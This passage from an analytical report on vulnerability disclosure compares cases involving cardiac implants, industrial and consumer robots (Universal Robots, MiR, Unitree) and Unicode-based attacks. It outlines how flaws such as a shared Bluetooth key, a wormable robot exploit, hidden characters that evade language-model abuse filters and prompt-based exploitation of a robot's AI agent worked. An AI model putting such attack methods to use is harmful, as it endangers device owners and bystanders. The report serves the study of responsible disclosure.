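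About 0.3% of some 83,000 monitored defibrillators went into backup mode in this way, all of them without the update. Most of those patients may never have received a wrong shock, but the rate is 100 times the FDA's figure for complete failure of a pacemaker during an update. Declining the update was therefore riskier for defibrillator patients than it looked. A repair to one part of the system had made another part less reliable, and retraining a language model can have the same kind of side effect. Menon's *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (2026) found no reported injuries or deaths from hacking in any of the FDA's 18 cybersecurity communications from 2013 to January 2025.

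### MedSec's reasons and the objections to them

Bone said her firm bypassed St. Jude because it expected the company to do nothing. In Dark Reading's *Cardiac Implant Flaw Patched, But Holes Remain*, she said others had told her that St. Jude turned them away when they tried to report flaws. RealClearHealth's *MedSec and St. Jude* (2016) reports her claim that researchers and the government had been warning the company since 2013. Techdirt's *Security Startup MedSec Shorts St. Jude Medical Stock To Punish It* (2016) quotes her fear of "some sort of a hush litigation situation" that would keep patients unaware of the risk.

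The best evidence for her view came later, in the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2017) to Abbott, which describes a security assessment that St. Jude had commissioned and received in April 2014. The assessors found that an attacker could exploit a universal unlock code built into the defibrillators for emergencies. St. Jude never listed the code as a hazard, and it rated its remaining risks as acceptable even though the assessors had found several of them inadequately controlled. In 2016, Livitt's team confirmed that anyone who knew a secret code, apparently the same one, could send commands to an implant.

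This shows that St. Jude mishandled a warning it had paid for, which makes it easier to believe that it would have ignored one from MedSec. But MedSec could not have relied on the letter in 2016, and it never tested its belief by sending St. Jude a report. Josh Corman of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, pointed out that St. Jude was one of the few device makers with a disclosure programme, and a finder who distrusted it could have gone to the FDA, which the company could not ignore. Bone doubted that the FDA alone would have made St. Jude commit the resources. Corman has the better argument, because a private report with a fixed deadline, copied to the FDA, would have shown whether Bone was right, and MedSec could still have published if St. Jude did nothing.

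Critics also objected that the report alarmed patients before they had any remedy. It did, but a 90-day window might not have prevented this, because the transmitter repair took 137 days with the whole industry watching, the pacemaker update took just over a year and the defibrillator update took 600 days. The cardiologist's advice to unplug the transmitter was harder to defend. The FDA judged that the transmitter's health benefits outweighed the cybersecurity risk, and the American Hospital Association (2017) reminded its members that patients needed to have it connected in January to receive the new software. Anyone who had left it unplugged would have missed the repair.

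Finders often get paid, so the objection to MedSec's profit should be about what it was paid for. Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode told Reuters, in a story carried by Lincoln Daily News, that a researcher who gives a flaw to the vendor for free gets no money. Peterson, who interviewed Bone on stage at his S4 conference in 2017, saw nothing wrong with earning money the way MedSec did but said anyone who tried it should expect "blowback". MedSec's share of short-selling profits depended on a falling share price, whereas a bounty is paid for a valid report. That arrangement gives the finder a reason to surprise the vendor and to describe the flaw as alarmingly as possible, and the profit doesn't depend on anyone repairing it.

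### How much the short sale achieved

The FDA's letter links the new transmitter software directly to the report of 25 August 2016. St. Jude reassessed its risks after reading the report, began a pilot release on 7 December and released the software to everyone on 9 January. Publicity very probably sped up the repair, since St. Jude had left serious weaknesses in place for more than two years after the private assessment of 2014.

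It is much less clear that the bet against the stock mattered. Nearly two weeks after the report, the shares were down only about 4%, a small loss for a company accused of selling dangerous implants. Muddy Waters had suggested that the flaws could wreck Abbott's $25 billion purchase of St. Jude, but Fortune (2017) reported that the sale closed the week before the FDA confirmed the flaws. By then St. Jude no longer had its own shareholders to punish it. The company also faced an FDA investigation, lawsuits from patients and months of bad press, any of which might have been enough on its own. No one can know what would have happened if MedSec had published the same findings without the bet.

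The hurry may also have let a fault through. The FDA criticised St. Jude for releasing the transmitter software outside its own procedures for corrective action, without confirming that it had fully investigated the cause or finished testing the repair. The account by Qian and colleagues does not show that a slower process would have caught the clash with old defibrillator firmware, but such testing should find this sort of fault. Bone said in January 2017 that she did not regret working with Muddy Waters but did not intend to do it again.

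## Universal Robots, from public bug lists in 2020 to a coordinated fix in 2026

Like MedSec, Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells security products for robots, had a commercial interest in the flaws it made public. In 2020 it spent a week publishing flaws in the robot arms of Universal Robots, a Danish vendor. Six years later another finder reported a flaw in those arms privately, and the vendor released a fix before anyone announced the problem. The 2020 campaign may have contributed to this change, but the vendor also had other reasons to change.

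### Why nobody took charge of security

Most industrial robots work behind fences because they would injure anyone they hit. A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an arm built to share a workspace with people, so it limits its own force and speed and stops when it bumps into something. Its control box is a Linux computer, and other machines can send it commands through a network port.

Universal Robots sells its arms through distributors. An integrator adds a gripper or a camera, writes the program and connects the arm to the rest of the production line, and the factory then runs it. Each of these companies could assume that security was another's job. In a 2022 statement printed in *CVE-2020-10265* (2020), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, Universal Robots said it had designed its older arms for factory networks where security "relies on boundary protection", meaning that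 it expected the factory's firewall to keep attackers out. According to Alias Robotics, the vendor also defended leaving the arms open because it made integration simpler.

During the 2020 campaign, one distributor publicly asked how anyone could attack robots on a factory's local network without breaking in to plug in a cable. Safety certification deals mainly with accidents and breakdowns, and an attacker can deliberately change the settings that the certificate depends on, but a factory that had bought a certified machine might easily have thought the certificate covered attacks. Factories also had limited means to fix problems themselves. Mayoral-Vilches, Glera-Picón and colleagues, most of them from Alias, reported that Universal Robots supplied repair parts only to certified companies.

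### IOActive's warning in 2017

In January 2017 IOActive, a Seattle security firm, privately told several robot makers about nearly 50 serious flaws. It published an overview without technical details early that year and the details in August. IOActive (2017) reported that Universal Robots' arms had authentication problems in many of their control protocols. Dark Reading's *How to Hack a Robot* describes an attack that combined six flaws in the arms. IOActive could remotely disable important safety features, and it warned that even a slow-moving arm had enough force to fracture a skull.

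Lucas Apa, one of the two researchers, told Bloomberg that most vendors had not been forthcoming in private and that "going public was the only option left". In the same story, published by Fortune as *Popular Robots Have Security Flaws That Could Make Them Dangerous* (2017), a Universal Robots spokesman said the company monitored potential vulnerabilities and put its products through rigorous safety certification, but he did not mention a patch.

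Other vendors had responded to private reports. Rethink Robotics, another cobot maker, appears to have patched the major problems in February 2017, about a month after IOActive contacted it. Stefano Zanero of the Politecnico di Milano, whose team had hacked a conventional ABB robot, told Dark Reading that ABB issued a patch promptly. He thought makers of conventional robots took security more seriously than cobot makers because an hour of downtime can cost their customers so much.

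Zanero's team and a researcher at the security company Trend Micro then reported two flaws in Universal Robots' controllers to the US government. IOActive had already disclosed the more serious one, which let anyone who could reach the controller run code on it. The resulting 2018 advisory, CISA's *Universal Robots Robot Controllers*, rates that flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. The only protection it offers is the vendor's advice to keep the robot behind a firewall and off any network it does not need. By then researchers had tried a private report, publicity and a government coordinator, but owners still had no patch to install.

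### The week of Universal Robots' bugs

Alias Robotics emailed Universal Robots in 2019 about flaws in three models, the UR3, UR5 and UR10. Alias says the vendor gave non-committal answers and then stopped replying. Alias also requested CVE numbers for some of the flaws, hoping that the organisations that assign them would help start a conversation. In December 2019, at a conference on open-source software for industrial robots, it demonstrated Akerbeltz, which it called the first ransomware for an industrial robot. Ransomware locks a device until its owner pays. Alias did not release the code. Universal Robots staff responded that they knew of no security issues that affected safety.

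Alias's dates don't quite fit together. It said that a 90-day disclosure window ended on 31 March 2020, so the window would have opened on 1 January. But it also said that almost four months had passed since its first report, which puts the report around the start of December. Alias began publishing the bugs on 30 March, a day early, but that hardly mattered, and the vendor may have had well over 90 days in all. On either timeline, Alias had also exploited the flaws in front of a conference audience before the vendor's time was up. That demonstration is harder to reconcile with a promise of private reporting, even without the code.

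From 30 March to 3 April, Alias and outside contributors filed bugs in the Robot Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue that Alias had helped to create. The final count was 86, and 76% of them were rated high or critical (a CVSS score of 7.0 or more). Alias said it knew of more than 400 bugs altogether.

These totals are misleading about what Alias had discovered. Going by the daily lists, only seven of the 86 flaws concern Universal Robots' own software or how it had set up the control box. The other 79 are in open-source parts that came with the control box, such as the Python programming language and a library for opening compressed files. Many of these were already public, including one in the remote-login software that had had a CVE number since 2016. Two entries for Python have identical descriptions.

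The vendor is still responsible for an outdated software component, and owners could not easily replace it themselves. But a high severity score for a flaw in a library usually reflects how badly someone could misuse the library in general, not whether the robot ever runs the faulty code or an attacker can reach it. Alias said it had confirmed more than 80 of the bugs as exploitable, though its account describes only about a dozen in any detail. The long list is good evidence that Universal Robots neglected maintenance, but weaker evidence that there were 86 ways to attack an arm.

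The seven were more worrying, and included a console that accepted commands without a password, scripts that ran automatically with full privileges, and add-on programs that the robot installed without checking for tampering. Bernhard Dieber, an outside contributor, filed RVD#1443, on the lack of authentication in the Dashboard Server, a service that lets other machines start and stop the robot's programs or shut the robot down. The Dashboard Server was insecure by design, like the controllers that Peterson criticised.

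### A shorter deadline for Mobile Industrial Robots

Alias next turned to Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), which makes wheeled robots that carry loads around factories and hospitals. Teradyne, an American company, owns both MiR and Universal Robots. Alias sent MiR five reports on 4 May 2020 with a deadline of 20 days, which it extended twice, by 15 days each time. It published on 24 June, after about 50 days. In *The week of Mobile Industrial Robots' bugs*, Alias acknowledged that this broke its usual 90-day rule. It justified the hurry by citing the severity of the flaws, the use of the robots in hospitals during the pandemic and MiR's failure to respond adequately.

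Alias had collected 143 bugs but published 14, because this time it decided to put quality first. Two were Linux flaws with CVE numbers from 2017, but most were specific to the robots. The most alarming was a default password on the safety controller. An attacker who used it could disable the emergency stop that keeps the robot from hitting things in its path.

MiR had wanted Alias to sign a ten-year non-disclosure agreement before discussing any cooperation, but Alias's lawyers advised against signing. When MiR asked for more help with its repairs, Alias replied that it could no longer afford to work unpaid. MiR said it was "uncertain as to why you bothered reaching out to us in the first place". It also told Alias to direct its requests to distributors, who were responsible for updates and any liability.

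MiR was clearly wrong to demand ten years of silence, and according to Alias, it had known about several of the critical flaws for more than six months. But MiR was attending meetings and promising a firmware update, and Alias published before that update arrived. Alias later said that in future it would bring in mediators early, be clearer about how much free help it could give, and avoid being pushy when offering its services. A coordinator might have prevented much of the quarrel, because neither side would have had to guess whether the other was negotiating about safety or about a contract.

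### What Alias stood to gain

Alias sold penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a customer's systems. It also sold the Robot Immune System, a product meant to protect robots from attack. On the day of the MiR disclosure, Alias Robotics (2020) issued a press release promoting this product as the first "vaccine" for robots. The company also presented the week of Universal Robots' bugs as a case study of its testing methods.

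None of this means that the flaws were false. Alias said it never asked for money for its findings or its silence, and unlike MedSec, it sold a product that might protect users. But that product was worth more to customers if the vendor's own repairs were late or poor. After its dispute with MiR, Alias announced that it would stop reporting vulnerabilities to MiR but keep adding protections against them to its Robot Immune System. This was its least defensible decision, because MiR's users could no longer count on Alias to tell the vendor about the remaining flaws, while Alias could sell protection against them.

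Alias offered its exploits only to licensed users of alurity, its testing software, for academic or industrial research, whereas Project Basecamp had given its exploits to everyone. The restriction kept working attacks away from casual troublemakers, but it also made the licence more valuable. It probably did little to protect owners from the worst design flaws. Cesar Cerrudo, Apa's colleague at IOActive, had told Dark Reading that some robots required no exploit because the vendor's own tools could send them commands.

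Alias also exaggerated when it said that IOActive's reports had produced no reaction from Universal Robots. The vendor had at least supplied advice for the 2018 advisory, and the advice was sound but incomplete. An arm behind a good firewall is much harder to attack, but many factories do not separate their robots from the rest of the network. Vera Mens, a researcher at Claroty, told SecurityWeek in 2026 that these networks are "often flat and lack proper segmentation" (*Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*). An attacker who has infected one office computer could then reach the robots without breaking into the building, which answers the distributor's question.

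### A coordinated fix for the Dashboard Server

Mens had found a new flaw in the Dashboard Server. The server passed some of its input to the control box's operating system without checking it properly, so anyone who could reach the server over the network could take over the control box without logging in. In *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), Universal Robots rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 and thanks Claroty for reporting it. The two companies coordinated the case through CISA and VINCE, CERT/CC's online platform for handling reports.

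Universal Robots released the fix on 19 March 2026, in version 5.25.1 of PolyScope 5, the software that runs the arms. The public CVE record appeared 50 days later, on 8 May, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). The vendor published its advisory on 11 May. CISA had received no reports of attacks by then. The advisory does not include the date Claroty reported the flaw, so it is not known how long the fix took.

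Owners who updated in March were protected before the flaw became public. But Universal Robots' *Release note Software version 5.25.x* (2026) listed the repair only as "Security fixes" among ordinary bug fixes. That gave factories little reason to stop production to install it, though attackers could still study the patch.

A second problem probably led more owners to update. On 24 March, Universal Robots' *Safety Notice* (2026) told customers to install the same version because the company's own testers had found that some network services kept running when the screen showed them as disabled. Some of these services accepted remote commands while a person was operating the arm at close range, so the arm could have moved unexpectedly and seriously injured someone. The firewall still worked, and its ports were closed by default, but an owner who had opened them might not have realised the services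 were exposed.

In May, Universal Robots advised owners who could not update to turn off the Dashboard Server if they did not need it, or to allow connections only from trusted machines. Turning it off may have had no effect on versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0, though the notice does not list the affected services. Restricting connections was therefore the safer choice.

### What the vendor now promises finders

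Universal Robots' current policy took effect on 26 August 2026, after the Claroty case. It promises to acknowledge every report, tell the finder whether the company has reproduced the flaw, and credit the finder in any advisory. The company offers a safe harbour but pays no bounties, and it treats a report with a demand for payment as extortion. Because a careless test could hurt someone, finders may only test robots in an empty, secured area and must stop at once if they think they can affect a safety function.

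The policy requires finders to keep the details confidential until both sides agree to publish, and Universal Robots' *Coordinated Disclosure* adds that the company may withhold a flaw if publishing it would expose users to excessive risk. In such cases the company promises to work out a timeline with the finder, but it sets no maximum. Finders can state a deadline on the reporting form, but one who published on day 90 without the company's agreement would apparently break the policy and might lose the safe harbour. The company therefore keeps the control over timing that a fixed window was meant to take away.

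Much of the 2020 list would now have trouble getting accepted. The policy generally excludes reports that only match a version number to a public CVE, unless the finder analyses whether the faulty code is reachable on the robot. That is a fair response to the 79 bugs in bundled parts. The policy also generally excludes documented, intended behaviour unless the finder can exploit it in a default or reasonably expected configuration. The Dashboard Server is explicitly in scope, but this exclusion could still lead to a dispute over a report like RVD#1443, because the server was designed without authentication.

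### Whether the pressure worked

In 2026, Universal Robots fixed CVE-2026-8153, a coding error in how the server handled commands. The flaw listed in 2020, RVD#1443, was the absence of any check on who was giving commands, and correcting the coding error does not add one.

The best evidence for the campaign is from May 2021, about 13 months after the week of bugs. Universal Robots' *Release note Software version 5.10.x.x* (2021) lists new settings to turn off remote access to the Dashboard Server, restrict network connections and block files that run automatically from a USB stick. These settings correspond closely to entries on the 2020 list, but they were mitigations. The release was also only for the newer e-Series arms, whereas Alias had mainly tested the previous generation.

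Universal Robots gave no reason for the new settings in the release note, and there is nothing comparable to the FDA's letter about St. Jude. IOActive and the 2018 advisory had also drawn attention to missing authentication, so the settings could have been a late response to them or part of a plan already under way. The timing and the close match make it likely that the campaign had some influence on version 5.10, though it probably wasn't the only cause.

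Alias's campaign is much harder to connect with the vendor's behaviour in 2026, because the vendor had other good reasons to act as it did. Universal Robots and MiR have since gained the authority to assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products. In Universal Robots' *Teradyne Robotics underscores commitment to cybersecurity with CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) status*, the company's president gave a commercial reason, saying that fear of attacks makes many manufacturers hesitate to buy digital equipment. Teradyne Robotics also holds a certificate for secure product development, listed in Universal Robots' *Cyber Security Management Certificate*. The new disclosure policy took effect 16 days before the Cyber Resilience Act required vendors selling in the EU to start reporting actively exploited flaws (Rockwell Automation, another maker of industrial equipment, gives the date of that requirement).

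Universal Robots accepted Claroty's report and thanked the finder by name, which is evidence against the common fear that a vendor attacked in public will refuse to work with finders afterwards. But this was six years after the public campaign, which may still have harmed relations in the meantime.

Universal Robots also changed the design in its newer software, PolyScope X. Network services are off at delivery, according to the company's *Cybersecurity Threat Assessment*, and ROS's *PolyScope version compatibility* lists a new interface that replaces the Dashboard Server. Arms that stay on PolyScope 5 keep the old server, and their owners still rely largely on a firewall to protect it.

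## Unitree robots and a vendor whose response changed, 2025 to 2026

Universal Robots took six years to get from public bug lists to a coordinated fix. Unitree, a Hangzhou company that makes robot dogs and humanoids, changed much faster. In July 2025 it stopped answering two finders who wanted to report a serious flaw. By the end of October it was answering a different finder within a day.

People who look for security flaws often study Unitree's robots because they can afford them. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, adds that many people already use these robots and probably don't know the risks.

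### The Go1's remote-access service

In spring 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre revealed that the Go1, an older robot dog, came with a remote-access service that owners had not asked for. The service could open a tunnel, a connection that lets someone elsewhere on the internet reach the dog and the network around it. Anyone who found the service's web interface could see the dogs' locations and watch live video from those online, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*. If the owner had kept the default password, an attacker could also take full control. *CVE-2025-2894*, an advisory from AHA!, a hacker group that can assign CVE numbers, adds that the dog's documentation did not mention the service.

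The chair of the US House committee on China called this an intentional breach of national security. Makris was less sure, and told Axios that it could have been "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". In a defence that TechBullion reprinted, Unitree argued that a backdoor has to be hidden, whereas any customer could find this service among the dog's files by logging in with the default password. This defence is poor because few owners would think to look and the same password helped attackers. Unitree also complained that hackers had "illegally obtained" the key to the service.

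Two days after the report, Unitree cancelled the access token that made remote control possible, which cut off access to every Go1 at once. It later shut down the whole service. The software stayed on the robots, so the CVE entry included advice to disable it, and Unitree put a patch on its website in April.

### UniPwn and four months of argument

On 14 April 2025 Makris found another flaw, in the Bluetooth service that owners use to connect a robot to Wi-Fi. It affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. These robots all shared one built-in encryption key, and anyone nearby who had the key could get past a very weak login check and run commands with full control. The finders called the exploit UniPwn.

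Makris and Finisterre (2025) give their side of the exchange with Unitree in *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis*. On 14 May, Finisterre emailed 13 Unitree addresses, including sales, marketing and human resources. In the subject line, he called the message a "first, and last attempt" to report a flaw. Unitree replied at once and raised the idea of a bounty programme, and two weeks later it created an address for security reports. But it refused to attend a demonstration or lend the finders a robot, and Makris says someone kept removing him from the email thread. On 26 June, Unitree asked for more time. On 20 July, it acknowledged that the G1 had known vulnerabilities and wrote that repairs could take "quarters or years". The finders heard nothing after 25 July.

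The finders claim in their summary that Unitree never acknowledged the problem or gave a timeline for repairs. The dated entries in the same write-up show a somewhat better response. Unitree did give an estimate, although "quarters or years" is too vague to be much of a timeline. The entries don't show when the finders handed over the technical details. The two sides seem to have spent two months arguing about terms and a separate software licensing complaint, so Unitree may have been estimating the repair time for a flaw it had not fully seen. A coordinator could have delivered the details in May and set a publication date.

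Makris posted the encryption key on X in July, less than 90 days after the first contact. On 20 September, 129 days after that contact, the finders published the whole flaw with a working exploit. Nine days later, Unitree announced on LinkedIn that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would release them soon. But according to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the updates available on 7 October left at least one of the four faults behind UniPwn unrepaired.

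The finders had good reason to publish a warning. A warning can also point people to workarounds, as the technology site Hackaday noted, but the UniPwn write-up had lessons for designers and no protective advice for owners. Mayoral-Vilches suggested through IEEE Spectrum that owners turn off Bluetooth and connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. Makris said that before he published, he had tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2, but that they ignored him.

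### Why a flaw that spreads raises the stakes

UniPwn was wormable, meaning an infected robot could find other vulnerable robots within Bluetooth range and infect them without human help. Bluetooth's short range is normally a protection because an attacker has to go near each target, but a walking robot can carry the infection to other robots. AHA! imagined police sending a robot to a hostage-taker, who takes control of it and walks it back towards the other robots.

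Such an infection grows if each infected robot reaches, on average, more than one vulnerable robot before somebody cleans it, and dies out if the average is below one. The average could easily exceed one in a laboratory with a dozen robots, while a single robot in a house probably has no others to infect. Owners who turn off Bluetooth also protect other people's robots, because each infected robot then has fewer to infect.

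A published exploit for an ordinary flaw mainly endangers the devices that someone chooses to attack. A pacemaker patient who declined an update put only their own device at risk. A wormable flaw can spread from one robot to another, so one careless experiment could reach robots that nobody meant to attack, and an owner who does nothing puts the neighbours at risk. Warnings are also more useful in this case, because each person who acts on one slows the spread. These are strong reasons to publish mitigations early and hold back the working exploit until most robots have a fix.

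Holding back the UniPwn exploit might not have gained much time, though, because the key was already public and the remaining faults were simple enough for a competent attacker to find. The danger was also less certain than the finders' term "robot botnet" suggested, since their write-up reports no trial in which one robot infected another.

### A faster reply to the next finder

In October 2025 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme and a colleague bought a Go2 and found two ways to take control of it. Laflamme gives the dates in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (2026). On 29 October he wrote to the security address that Unitree had created during its argument with Finisterre. Unitree answered the next day and asked him to test newer firmware. By 18 November its engineers had reproduced both flaws, and a day later the company launched an official disclosure programme. It released new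 firmware on 24 February 2026, 118 days after his first email, and Laflamme published his findings a few days later.

Laflamme described the security team as prompt, respectful and badly short of staff, but other parts of his account are less flattering to Unitree. In early November a researcher at a Chinese security lab posted his confidential report on X, using a private link that Laflamme had given only to Unitree. Laflamme thought the researcher had made an honest mistake, but somebody had passed the link on. Unitree will probably leave one of the flaws in the Go2's EDU version because of what that version is for. If its users need the open access that the flaw relies on, that version is insecure by design, and a longer disclosure window would not help.

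Laflamme thought Unitree was trying to rebuild trust after UniPwn, and the timing fits, since the company first replied to him 40 days after UniPwn was published. Unitree was also preparing to go public at a target valuation of about $7 billion, and the House committee was investigating the Go1. Public pressure probably sped up the change, but Unitree had created the address in May, advertised for security staff around June and told Finisterre in July that a security portal was coming, all before the exploit came out. Laflamme also made the engineers' job easier by sending technical details and a video as soon as they replied.

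### A flaw published without telling the vendor

Makris had said in the UniPwn write-up that he would publish any further Unitree flaws without warning the company, and he did so with CVE-2026-1442. Unitree encrypted its robots' firmware update files with a key that anyone could work out from its update software, so a robot could not distinguish a genuine update from an altered one. AHA! reserved the CVE number on 26 January 2026 and published the flaw on 26 February, when Makris also released a tool for unpacking and rebuilding the files.

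AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) says that nobody had tried to notify Unitree, "given past hostility to vulnerability disclosure communications". Makris had grounds for that description, because Unitree had dropped him from emails and stopped replying. Unitree had also complained that hackers obtained a key illegally, which would have made any finder cautious. The leak of Laflamme's report was another reason to hesitate before giving Unitree anything confidential.

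But the description was out of date. When Makris first approached AHA! on 30 December, Unitree had been running its disclosure programme for six weeks and had already reproduced flaws that another finder had reported. Laflamme's praise for the security team appeared at almost the same time as the advisory. An email to Unitree in January would have shown whether the company had changed.

Even if Unitree had still been hostile, a firm deadline would have been a better response than no notice. AHA! could itself have sent Unitree the report when it reserved the number, sparing Makris another argument, and still published on the day it did. Unitree would then have had a month to start work on digitally signed updates, the defence AHA! recommended.

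The missing notice probably did little harm here. AHA! knew of no public method for installing an altered update on a robot without its owner's knowledge, so an attacker would have needed special access or a second flaw. But Makris had made giving no notice a rule for all future flaws, including ones that might be much easier to exploit. Alias Robotics made the same mistake when it stopped reporting flaws to MiR after one bad experience.

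### The G1 findings of August 2026

Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1, a humanoid robot that weighs roughly 90 pounds and costs about $20,000. He published his write-up, *UniBLEed*, on 27 August 2026. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes it at length and describes two routes to full control of the robot.

One route went through the G1's AI chatbot service, which accepts files that give the chatbot extra knowledge. The service barely checked the names of these files, so an attacker on the robot's network could put a harmful program where the robot would run it. This was an ordinary coding error that could also occur in software without AI, and a programmer can repair it by correcting the check, without retraining the model behind the chatbot. Other finders have attacked the AI itself. The programme of a December 2025 conference run by CCC, the German hackers'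 association, lists a talk in which Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao exploited the AI agent in Unitree's robots through its prompts. Both flaws could reasonably be called "AI flaws", but a vendor would need different skills to repair them.

The other route started with Bluetooth. Unitree's servers were meant to protect each G1's secret key, but they gave it to any logged-in Unitree account without checking who owned the robot. A nearby attacker could then use the key, together with a memory error in the robot's firmware, to take control of the robot. Laflamme showed that one G1 could attack another this way, though he tested only two robots in one room.

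Unitree added the missing ownership check to its servers in July, about two months after the report. On 6 August it paid Laflamme $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the chatbot flaw. The $5,000 total was small for three months of work, but much more than Makris and Finisterre had got from the company. According to Paganini, Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal.

The firmware fix took longer. On 28 August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not identify any firmware version that repaired either flaw. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, five days after Laflamme published. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that this version blocks the Bluetooth attack, although Laflamme has not checked. It's less clear whether the update also repairs the chatbot service. The same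 article reports that Laflamme's bounties have since reached $6,700.

Waiting another week would have been better for owners, if Laflamme knew the firmware was nearly ready. But the server fix had already broken the attack as he demonstrated it, so readers couldn't simply repeat it against a stranger's robot. This made publication much safer than it had been with UniPwn.

### Repairs on the server and repairs on the robot

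Unitree fixed the key flaw with a single change to its own servers, which immediately protected even G1 owners who had never heard of the problem. The memory error was in software on each robot, so Unitree had to write and test new firmware, which every robot then had to install.

| Flaw | Place of repair | Time taken | What owners had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 remote access | Unitree's servers | 2 days after the report | Nothing, to stop the remote access |
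| UniPwn | Each robot | Still incomplete 146 days after first contact | Install a repair once Unitree released one |
| Laflamme's Go2 report | Each robot | 118 days after first contact | Install new firmware |
| G1 key given to any account | Unitree's servers | About two months after the report | Nothing |
| G1 memory error | Each robot | Firmware released roughly one to two months after the server repair | Install new firmware |

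These few cases can't show how much faster server repairs are in general. Both of Unitree's repairs were also simple, since it only had to cancel a token in one case and add a check in the other. But with a server repair, nobody has to wait for owners to act, however long the vendor takes to prepare it. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a flaw that let someone with the certificate from one Shark robot vacuum send commands to others. A finder watching one region of the cloud service saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in a day. Shark's maker repaired the flaw on the cloud side in July 2026, so owners did not have to install anything.

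Automatic updates make robots easier to repair, and Unitree sent firmware to the Go2 over the internet. But these updates don't reach a robot that is switched off or that its owner has disconnected for safety. An owner who followed Mayoral-Vilches's advice and put a robot on a network with no internet access would have to install later repairs by hand.

Many robot flaws may never be fixed. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, released a database with 255 records specific to robots. The database had confirmed evidence of a fix for 49.8% of them, compared with 90% for AI software. Fixes that vendors made without announcing them could explain part of the gap.

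Server repairs also have weaknesses. The Go1 and G1 key flaws were so serious because one central service could expose many robots at once. The new ownership check also did nothing about keys that the servers had already given out. As The Hacker News noted, the Bluetooth flaws remained, and an attacker who had obtained a robot's key before July could keep using it until the robot itself was changed. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can likewise keep using the old copy.

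## Language models and three flaws reported to vendors before publication, 2021 to 2024

Like Unitree's server repairs, a change to a hosted model reaches every customer without anyone installing it, so coordinated disclosure should be easier than for a controller or a pacemaker. In the first of three disclosures between 2021 and 2024, nearly all the vendors did nothing. In the other two, vendors acted before publication by refusing certain requests or limiting what customers could see, but they did not change the models' weights.

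### Two attacks on the same text standard

Computers store text as numbers, and a standard called Unicode defines which number stands for which character. Some characters are invisible, and some look identical, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". Control characters can reverse the direction of text so that Hebrew and English can share a line. Two sentences can therefore look the same on a screen even though a program receives different numbers for each.

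*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) used these differences to attack language-processing systems such as translation services and filters for abusive posts. One hidden change could make a vulnerable model much less accurate, and three could break most models. The attacks worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google and on models published by Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face. An attacker could, for example, hide hate speech from a filter or make a translation service mistranslate a document that looked normal to human readers.

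The paper appeared on 18 June 2021. Eight days later, Nicholas Boucher, a doctoral student at Cambridge, and his supervisor Ross Anderson thought of using similar tricks on source code, the text that programmers write and a compiler translates into a program a computer can run. With hidden direction characters, code could look harmless to a human reviewer while the compiler read it differently. They called the attack Trojan Source, and it worked in almost every modern programming language they tried. The attack was especially worrying for open-source projects, which accept code from strangers and pass it on to the many products that depend on them.

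### The compiler makers' 99 days

Boucher (2024) reports in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* that his team sent 13 companies and open-source organisations a two-page summary of Trojan Source, with suggested defences, between 25 July and 4 August 2021. Five of them used outside platforms to sort incoming reports. These platforms often replied within hours but closed many of the reports as harmless because the flaw was unlike those they usually handled. The team usually got further by asking for one of the vendor's own employees to review the report. Some vendors that handled reports themselves also ignored or stalled them until the team wrote to people it already knew there.

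Nine of the 13 organisations had bounty programmes, and five paid a total of $11,232. Two of those five had at first refused to pay.

After six weeks the team asked CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC accepted the case the same day and brought in more vendors, bringing the total to 19. Its help saved the team a great deal of work, since answering questions from the first 13 vendors had already become a full-time job. But vendors typically don't pay bounties for flaws reported through CERT/CC, so a finder who wants the money does better to report to each paying vendor separately and leave the others uninformed. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022), a summary on the Cambridge researchers' blog, calls this a potentially dangerous misalignment of incentives. Boucher wants bounty programmes to pay for reports made through shared channels, which would remove the conflict.

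Several of the vendors could assign CVE numbers, but none did. Boucher thinks they were reluctant to attach their names to a flaw that affected the whole industry. The team asked MITRE, which sponsors the CVE catalogue, and got two numbers the same day. Vendors then became noticeably more attentive, even though MITRE doesn't appear to judge whether a report describes a real vulnerability.

The flaw was hard to keep secret among so many recipients. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, searched more than a billion saved changes for signs of the attack and found that two recipients of the confidential report had been trying out the technique in public. Some groups also got much less notice than others. The maintainers of Linux operating systems share a private mailing list where reports can stay secret for at most 14 days, so the team wrote to it on 18 October, 14 days before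 publication.

The team published on 1 November, 99 days after the first report. GitHub and the Rust compiler now warn about suspicious direction characters. In his thesis abstract, Boucher credits the disclosure with patches to "dozens" of products, but he describes only 11 in his detailed account of the public patches. Some of those were partial. GitHub's, for example, did not address invisible or look-alike characters. Another came from the developers of the Julia language, whom nobody had told in advance, so at least one patch resulted from publication rather than the private warning.

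Other vendors declined to act. Oracle closed the report about Java as "Not a Bug" and argued that code review tools should catch the attack. Either the compiler or the code editor could block the attack, so the makers of each could say the other should fix the problem.

### Two years with almost no change to language models

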